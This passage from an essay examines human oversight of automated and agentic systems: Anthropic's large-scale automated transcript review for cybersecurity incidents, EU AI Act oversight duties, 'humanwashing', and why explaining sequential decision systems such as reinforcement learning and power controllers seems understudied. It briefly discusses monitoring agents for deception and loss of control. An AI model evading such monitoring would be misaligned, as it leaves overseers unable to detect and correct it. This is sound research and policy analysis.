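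One of the four cybersecurity incidents took even longer to find. It happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, left out the transcripts that contained it. The company discovered them in August while gathering material to share with METR, whose staff later became embedded evaluators at Anthropic. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

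Reading all 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. Review on this scale has to be largely automatic, and people see only what the software selects. The software also has to search the right records, which it failed to do in the first attempt.

### The EU's human-oversight duty

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, in managing workers and as safety components in the electricity supply. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to:

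- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- ignore or override that output;
- intervene or stop the system.

Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must give the job of overseeing it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The act therefore covers most of what a supervisor needs, but it doesn't specify how much time overseers should have for each decision or how many mistakes they should catch. Wilson and colleagues say the meaning of effective oversight is complex and not yet clear in law. An operator who approves 97 percent of requests could have all the powers on the list and hardly ever use them.

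The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for uses such as hiring and electricity supply, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. A postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Does the human mainly take the blame?

Some critics think human oversight duties do more for the organisations that use automated systems than for the people affected. Wilson and colleagues draw on the legal and policy scholar Ben Green, who argues that oversight rules are based on an assumption, unsupported by evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In Green's view, such rules let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for using the language of human oversight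 to make a system look safer than it is.

The law can give a company a reason to add a person who does very little. Europe's data protection rules give people some rights only over decisions that software makes alone, so a company could try to avoid the duties that come with those rights by having an employee click "approve". The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have created a similar incentive by leaving out systems in which a human played a role.

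The person supervising the system may also be blamed when it fails. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, while the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone and was partly to blame. But Uber chose to rely on one person's constant attention to a car that usually drove itself, and decades of research had shown that people do that job badly.

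Courts don't have to accept that a human made a decision just because one was nominally involved. In the 2023 case that drivers brought against Uber, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that staff involvement in blocking accounts was little more than symbolic, so the rules on automated decisions applied. Wilson and colleagues propose asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. They expect combining people and machines to work where designers pay attention to what people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes a difference.

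Anthropic replies to a different part of the objection, arguing that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Experienced users interrupt more often, which is consistent with this argument, but their interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes they miss.

An operator can measure how often its staff catch errors by planting known mistakes, as Anthropic did with its testers. If they caught 14 percent of the planted errors, the operator could no longer honestly describe its staff as a safeguard, and a court would have a reason to look past the person on duty to whoever designed the job. This seems the best answer to the critics, because it gives them a number they can check instead of an assumption that supervision works.

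An operator who scored well on such a test could still approve all ten cuts to B, and blaming that operator would not change the tie-breaking rule.

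## Is the subject understudied, and why?

When Nashed and colleagues wrote in 2023 of "a relative lack of research" on explaining sequential decisions, they gave no figures. Their complaint is justified only if three things are true:

- Researchers have done less work on explaining sequential systems than on explaining predictive ones.
- Sequential systems are not so rare, or so little in need of explanation, that this would account for the difference.
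- The missing work would be useful.

The first claim is almost certainly true of the number of papers, but nobody seems to have shown that it holds relative to the size of each field. The second was doubtful when the modern field began and has become much more convincing since. Whether the third is true depends on which kind of work is missing.

### Counting the papers

The largest count comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), which found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade in Scopus, a database of research papers.

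Paper counts for reinforcement learning are far smaller. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers, and Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, reviewed 189. Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed 520 search results to 25 papers. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in a survey with the same main title as Saulières's, found 92 candidates and discussed 49.

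| Review | Papers | Period | How the reviewers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 | The past decade | Keywords in the title or abstract |
| Saulières | Over 250 | Up to 2024 | Twelve earlier surveys, the papers cited in them, and Google Scholar |
| Bekkemoen | 189 | 2017 to mid-2022 | Keywords, then reading, then following citations |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 | 2014 to 2019 | Keywords, then reading, then following citations |

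The figures 250 and 18,254 are counts of different things, so their ratio, 1.4 percent, is not the share of the research that concerns sequential systems. Suh and colleagues' total is the number of papers their search returned, and nobody read most of them to check that they explain anything. The search also matched only papers that contained "XAI" or a word such as "explainable" next to "AI" or "machine learning", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only "explainable reinforcement learning".

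The smaller counts also differ from each other. Bekkemoen left out work on several agents learning together, papers without peer review, and papers in which explainability was a by-product. Saulières was more inclusive. Eight of the 20 papers Saulières lists on hierarchical policies, which divide a task into subtasks, were not mainly about making the policy interpretable. All the smaller reviews are about reinforcement learning, so they leave out most research on explaining plans.

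A fair comparison would also allow for the size of each field. If $E$ is the number of papers that explain a kind of system and $N$ is the number of all papers about that kind of system, the relevant figure is

$$\frac{E_{\text{sequential}}/N_{\text{sequential}}}{E_{\text{predictive}}/N_{\text{predictive}}}$$

A value below 1 would mean that researchers explain sequential systems less often than one would expect from the size of the field. None of these reviews gives either value of $N$, and the values of $E$ are uncertain enough to change the answer. If 250 and 18,254 are taken at face value, there would be a proportional shortage if more than 1.4 papers were published on sequential systems for every 100 on predictive ones, which seems very likely.

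But Wells and Bednarz kept only 20 of the 404 different papers their search returned, and added five from citations. If equally strict reading reduced the 18,254 in the same proportion, about 900 would remain, and the threshold would rise to 28 percent. This assumption is extreme, since many of the papers they dropped weren't about reinforcement learning. Still, because the threshold could be anywhere from 1.4 to 28 percent, the comparison can't show whether the subject is understudied.

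Keyword searches also miss many relevant studies. Bekkemoen searched five databases with a long list of terms and found 136 suitable studies, then found another 53, more than a quarter of the final list, by following citations.

Without a good count, the main evidence for a proportional shortage is the judgement of specialists. Baier and colleagues, who organised the Dagstuhl seminar, wrote in 2024 that research on explainable AI had largely concentrated on how models turn inputs into outputs, and that sequential decisions had only recently received attention. They repeated the point in their 2026 overview. These opinions are informed but not fully independent, because the same five people organised the seminar and wrote the overview, and Nashed took part in the seminar. People who work on a subject may also be more likely than others to think it neglected.

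The shortage may be shrinking. Of the 25 papers in Wells and Bednarz's review, four appeared in 2017, six in 2018 and 15 in 2019. Bekkemoen's first search, in October 2021, led to 121 relevant studies, and a repeat nine months later led to 183.

### Explanations before 2017

One objection to the claim that the subject is understudied is that researchers were explaining plans and agents long before anyone used the term "explainable reinforcement learning". According to Bekkemoen, research on explainable AI goes back to the expert systems of the early 1970s, such as MYCIN. These programs applied rules written by people. Baier and colleagues write that researchers in that field had long believed people would not use an expert system unless it could justify its decisions, and cite a 1991 paper by Swartout, Paris and Moore as an example. In 1992, Kambhampati and Hendler described a way to record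 why each part of a plan was valid.

In 1994, Johnson built an agent that resembles work done much later. It flew a simulated fighter plane and could answer questions about its decisions afterwards. To answer, it went back to the moment of a decision, changed the situation repeatedly, and recorded which changes led it to act differently. For the power controller, this would mean rerunning the hot afternoon with different battery levels and forecasts until the controller drained the battery instead of cutting B. The method needs no access to the agent's internal workings, so it would also suit a neural network.

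The objection is correct about the history, and it is a good reason to distrust counts that start in 2014 or 2017. But it doesn't show that the old methods solved the problem. Gunning and Aha argue in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that early systems could show the steps of their reasoning, but that users needed more than this and the systems were too brittle for the real world. Modern learned policies also lack the explicit rules and goals that made it possible to trace the older systems' reasoning.

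### Was there less need?

The second premise is that less use or need doesn't explain the difference. David Gunning, who managed the explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave some evidence against this premise in an interview for TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019).

Intelligence analysts were already using machine learning to choose what to investigate. One analyst told Gunning that she had to put her name on the recommendations she passed on and would get the blame if one was wrong. Gunning said of autonomous systems that "we don't quite see that problem out in the field yet". It made sense at that time for researchers to begin with predictive systems, because people were already having trouble with them.

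But researchers do not seem to have simply followed demand, because the early work on sequential systems did not concentrate on the ones in use. Of the 25 papers that Wells and Bednarz reviewed, 16 used video games and only two concerned autonomous vehicles, which surprised the reviewers because so many of the papers mentioned such vehicles.

Nashed and colleagues, writing four years after the interview, described sequential systems as widely deployed, citing autonomous driving and power grids. They also said they knew of no working system that followed explicit ethical rules. Both can be true, because a power controller can affect thousands of homes without containing any ethical rules. By 2026, dispatch software was assigning work to drivers, and companies were letting language-model agents run commands for long stretches without approval. Low use may therefore explain the field's early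 priorities, but it does little to justify a shortage of research today.

### Did DARPA favour classifiers?

In their 2026 overview, Baier and colleagues trace much of the modern field's identity to the DARPA programme. They believe its priorities and the kinds of system it emphasised led early researchers to concentrate on classifiers and often overlook sequential decisions.

DARPA's documents support this only in part. The programme began in May 2017 and had two problem areas, data analytics and autonomy. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the agency chose them to represent classification and reinforcement learning. In data analytics, an analyst might need to know why a system had picked out a particular video. In autonomy, an operator would send a simulated drone on missions and review its decisions afterwards.

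Gunning and Aha report that, of the 11 developer teams, five worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both. Eight teams therefore worked on data analytics and six on autonomy, a modest imbalance. These counts don't show how much money went to each area, and a team that covered both might have spent most of its time on one.

Milani and colleagues credit the same programme with stimulating interest in explainable reinforcement learning. They say it widened from supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, to other tasks. If so, it widened very early, because Gunning's November 2017 presentation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, already includes the autonomy teams. One of them, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, planned to create "a new scientific discipline" for explainable reinforcement learning and proposed test problems that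 included autonomy in the electrical grid.

It is hard to argue that DARPA left sequential systems out, because the programme's researchers also contributed to methods that the field still uses. Martin Erwig, of the Oregon State team, was the lead author of a 2018 paper on splitting an agent's expected reward into meaningful parts.

Timing may explain the early emphasis on classifiers better than funding does. Bekkemoen links the renewed interest in explanation to the success of deep neural networks in an image recognition contest in 2012. The best-known successes of deep reinforcement learning, in Atari games and Go, came a few years later, so researchers had opaque classifiers to study and worry about first. This is an inference from the dates, and nobody has tested it against the alternatives.

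### No labelled right answers

Wells and Bednarz suggest that the way reinforcement learning works makes its decisions harder to explain. A classifier usually learns from examples that people have labelled, while a reinforcement learner mostly learns from the results of its own actions, so there is no human record of which action was right in each situation, or why.

Researchers can create such a record, but it takes work. Ehsan and colleagues asked people to play Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road, and to say aloud why they made each move. They then trained a network to produce similar reasons for an agent's moves. People rated these better than random reasons and about as good as ones prepared by humans. But asking for a reason after every move would exhaust players in a longer game. The method also produces reasons a person might have had, which may not be the agent's.

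The lack of labelled explanations is a real difficulty for explanations in ordinary language. It is less convincing as a general cause of the shortage of research, because many methods need no such labels. A saliency map requires only the network and a screen image to blur, and a surrogate decision tree can learn from the network's choices. Missing labels may therefore have influenced which methods researchers chose more than how many papers they wrote.

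### The cost of simulators and deployment

Nashed and colleagues put more weight on the cost and danger of deployment, which researchers can only partly avoid by using simulators. The test problems in published work fit this account. Wells and Bednarz report that all 25 papers they reviewed used toy examples or deliberately small cases, usually because the number of possible situations grows so quickly. Hayes and Shah, for example, tested their question-answering system on small tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. In a study of network controllers by Kazak and colleagues, a single query to check the system's behaviour took more than 40 seconds. Only four of the 25 reviewed papers linked to open-source code, so later researchers often had to rebuild what others had already made.

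None of this measures how much research the cost prevented. Cost can't easily explain a lack of new methods, because games are cheap to simulate and researchers could try out most new methods on Pac-Man. It explains the lack of studies on working power plants much better.

### Separate communities

Researchers in planning, reinforcement learning and robotics have tended to work on explanation separately. In their 2026 overview, Baier and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning researchers have many ways to summarise a policy, while planning researchers have few, even though their plans and policies can be just as complicated. They found no method in any of these areas that could not in principle be useful in the others. Saulières notes that even within reinforcement learning, researchers have not agreed on how to classify explanations.

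It is less clear that division reduces the total amount of research. Three groups working separately might produce more papers than one group working together, because they would repeat each other's work. Division more likely slows the spread of good ideas.

The subject also looks smaller than it is because the research is divided among fields. Roboticists have worked since at least 2013 on "legible" motion, which lets a person tell early what a robot is going to do. For example, a robot arm might curve out to the left as it starts to reach for the left-hand cup. This research helps people understand a sequential system, but a search for "explainable reinforcement learning" would probably not find it.

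### Visibility and incentives

The two remaining causes are conjectures. One is that sequential systems are not very visible to the public, as Nashed and colleagues pointed out. A household that loses power may not know that software selected it for the outage, whereas someone refused a loan knows that a decision went against them.

Harm from sequential systems may be less familiar than harm from predictive ones. Bekkemoen's review is about reinforcement learning, yet it opens its case for explanation with two predictive systems: an image classifier that could rely on a watermark instead of the object in the picture, and a program for predicting reoffending that journalists had accused of racial bias. But the visibility of sequential systems varies a great deal. Driverless cars attract plenty of attention, and ride-hailing drivers were aware enough of their dispatch software to take two companies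 to court over it.

Nashed and colleagues also expect private companies to avoid this research because it would be costly and could put people at risk. Wells and Bednarz add that a company may not want its system to reveal commercial interests or trade secrets. Neither paper gives data on what companies spend. The concern about secrets applies equally to a bank's credit model, so it can't by itself explain why researchers have studied sequential decision systems less than models of that kind.

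Incentives can also encourage research on the subject. A company that sells a programming agent loses customers if they can't tell what the agent is doing, which may be one reason AI companies now publish so much about supervising agents.

### Have language-model agents changed the balance?

The latest XRL count stops at 2024, before much of the research on language-model agents. *From Features to Actions* (2026), an example of this newer work, argues that when an agent works through a series of observations, reasoning steps and tool calls, researchers have to explain the whole trajectory. A list of influential input features would not show, for example, where a failed task first went wrong. The paper proposes that explanations of agents should come with a record of the run and evidence that the explanation matches it.

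This is close to what Nashed and colleagues wanted, and it comes from a well-funded part of AI with many researchers. Sequential systems might no longer be the neglected half of the field if one counted the tests of written reasoning, the searches of agents' transcripts and the work of embedded evaluators. Nobody has counted these, and extending the existing surveys to 2026 wouldn't provide the count, because they searched for papers on reinforcement learning and many papers on agents don't use that term.

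A change in the total amount of research could also leave some systems understudied. A language-model agent writes its reasoning and commands in words that a person can read, but the power controller does not, so a method for checking an agent's stated reasons would not help the residents of B.

### The gap in methods

The third premise is that the missing work would be useful. This is hard to believe of new explanation methods in general. There are already more than 250 papers, and another method for highlighting parts of an Atari screen would probably help nobody.

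Methods that address the sequential nature of decisions are understudied. Bekkemoen found that many methods borrow from predictive systems and explain an action only by its immediate context. The review's table has 199 entries for 189 studies, because some studies appear under two headings. Of these entries, 41 concern feature importance, 34 concern simpler policies that imitate the original, and 18 concern policies that are readable by design. Bekkemoen judges that none of these three groups, which together make up 47 percent of the entries, can explain an action by its long-term consequences.

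Counting papers understates how understudied the subject is, because almost half of this research explains sequential systems without answering the question that most distinguishes them from classifiers. A readable policy can still be useful for other purposes. The Dagstuhl organisers listed other topics they considered under-researched, including explanations that continue as a conversation over time and explanations that let people contest a decision when both they and the system may be wrong.

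### The gap in user testing

Too few researchers test explanations on people, but this is as much a problem for predictive systems as for sequential ones. Suh and colleagues screened 18,254 papers and found 253 with terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested human involvement. They removed 16 that were off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested an explanation on people, or 0.7 percent of the original total.

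The true figure is probably higher, because the search counted only papers with a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and its list of phrases left out the common term "user study". Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold undercount would mean only 7 percent of papers had tested on people. But they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had evaluated explanations with users. Conference papers may be better tested than others, so the figure for the whole field could be anywhere between these estimates.

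Wells and Bednarz found some kind of user test in eight of the 25 papers they reviewed, or 32 percent. This is higher than either figure for explainable AI in general. A sample of 25 is too small to show that researchers test explanations of sequential systems more often, but it gives no evidence that they test them less.

The rate of user studies also depends on the method. Bekkemoen lists 18 studies of policies designed to be readable. Only two included a user study, so the other 16 did not test with users whether people could read the policies.

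The field needs good tests as well as more of them. Thirteen of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted didn't report how many people took part. Many of the 128 asked participants little more than whether they found the explanation explainable, or compared it with an alternative that was obviously worse. Sequential systems particularly lack tests with professionals who supervise a long run of linked decisions.

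### The gap in audits and ethical consequences

Nashed and colleagues are most convincing about audits and harm. In 2023 they noted the lack of research on audits and knew of no rigorous study of the harm that deployed sequential systems cause. They described researchers as "almost completely in the dark" about how their systems affect the world outside the model. The embedded evaluators at AI companies have since begun to examine agents' behaviour, but they look mainly for deception and loss of control, not for neighbourhoods that lose power more often than others.

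The problem may be understudied because it lies outside the usual work of two research communities. People who study algorithmic fairness usually compare error rates or outcomes across groups, and they have mostly studied predictive systems. People who study ethical decision-making usually ask whether each action obeys a set of rules. Some of their first systems were for military use and took their rules from the laws of war, and later ones drew on utilitarianism, Kant or the golden rule.

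Most such rules would permit each cut to B, because somebody had to lose power and B's loss was no greater than A's would have been. Comparing neighbourhoods would reveal the problem at once, but the researchers who make such comparisons were mostly studying loans, hiring and prison sentences.

Some research does connect the two, on the multi-armed bandit problem. A bandit system repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, and its choices don't change the situation it faces next. Liu and colleagues developed a way to choose two options about equally often if their rewards are similar enough, and other researchers have developed methods that guarantee each option is chosen a minimum number of times.

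In the simple version of the power example, either method would help the residents of B by making the two neighbourhoods share the cuts. The battery is full again on every hot afternoon, so choosing between A and B is a bandit problem. The methods are much harder to extend to a plant where today's cut changes tomorrow's demand. Nashed and colleagues found relatively few attempts to define fairness for such problems.

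They also knew of no research on how developers design these models in practice. Developers often choose the states and rewards by instinct or on an expert's advice, and publish them without giving reasons. In the power example, somebody set the harm a power cut does to a neighbourhood at 4, and every later calculation depends on that number. Researchers could study this by interviewing the people who choose such numbers, without needing a simulator or a power plant.

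A first study of who is harmed would not have to be expensive. For a power company, it would take a list of outages, a map of the neighbourhoods and some information about who lives in them. Cost is therefore a weak explanation for the lack of such studies, though the company may have good reasons not to share its list of outages.
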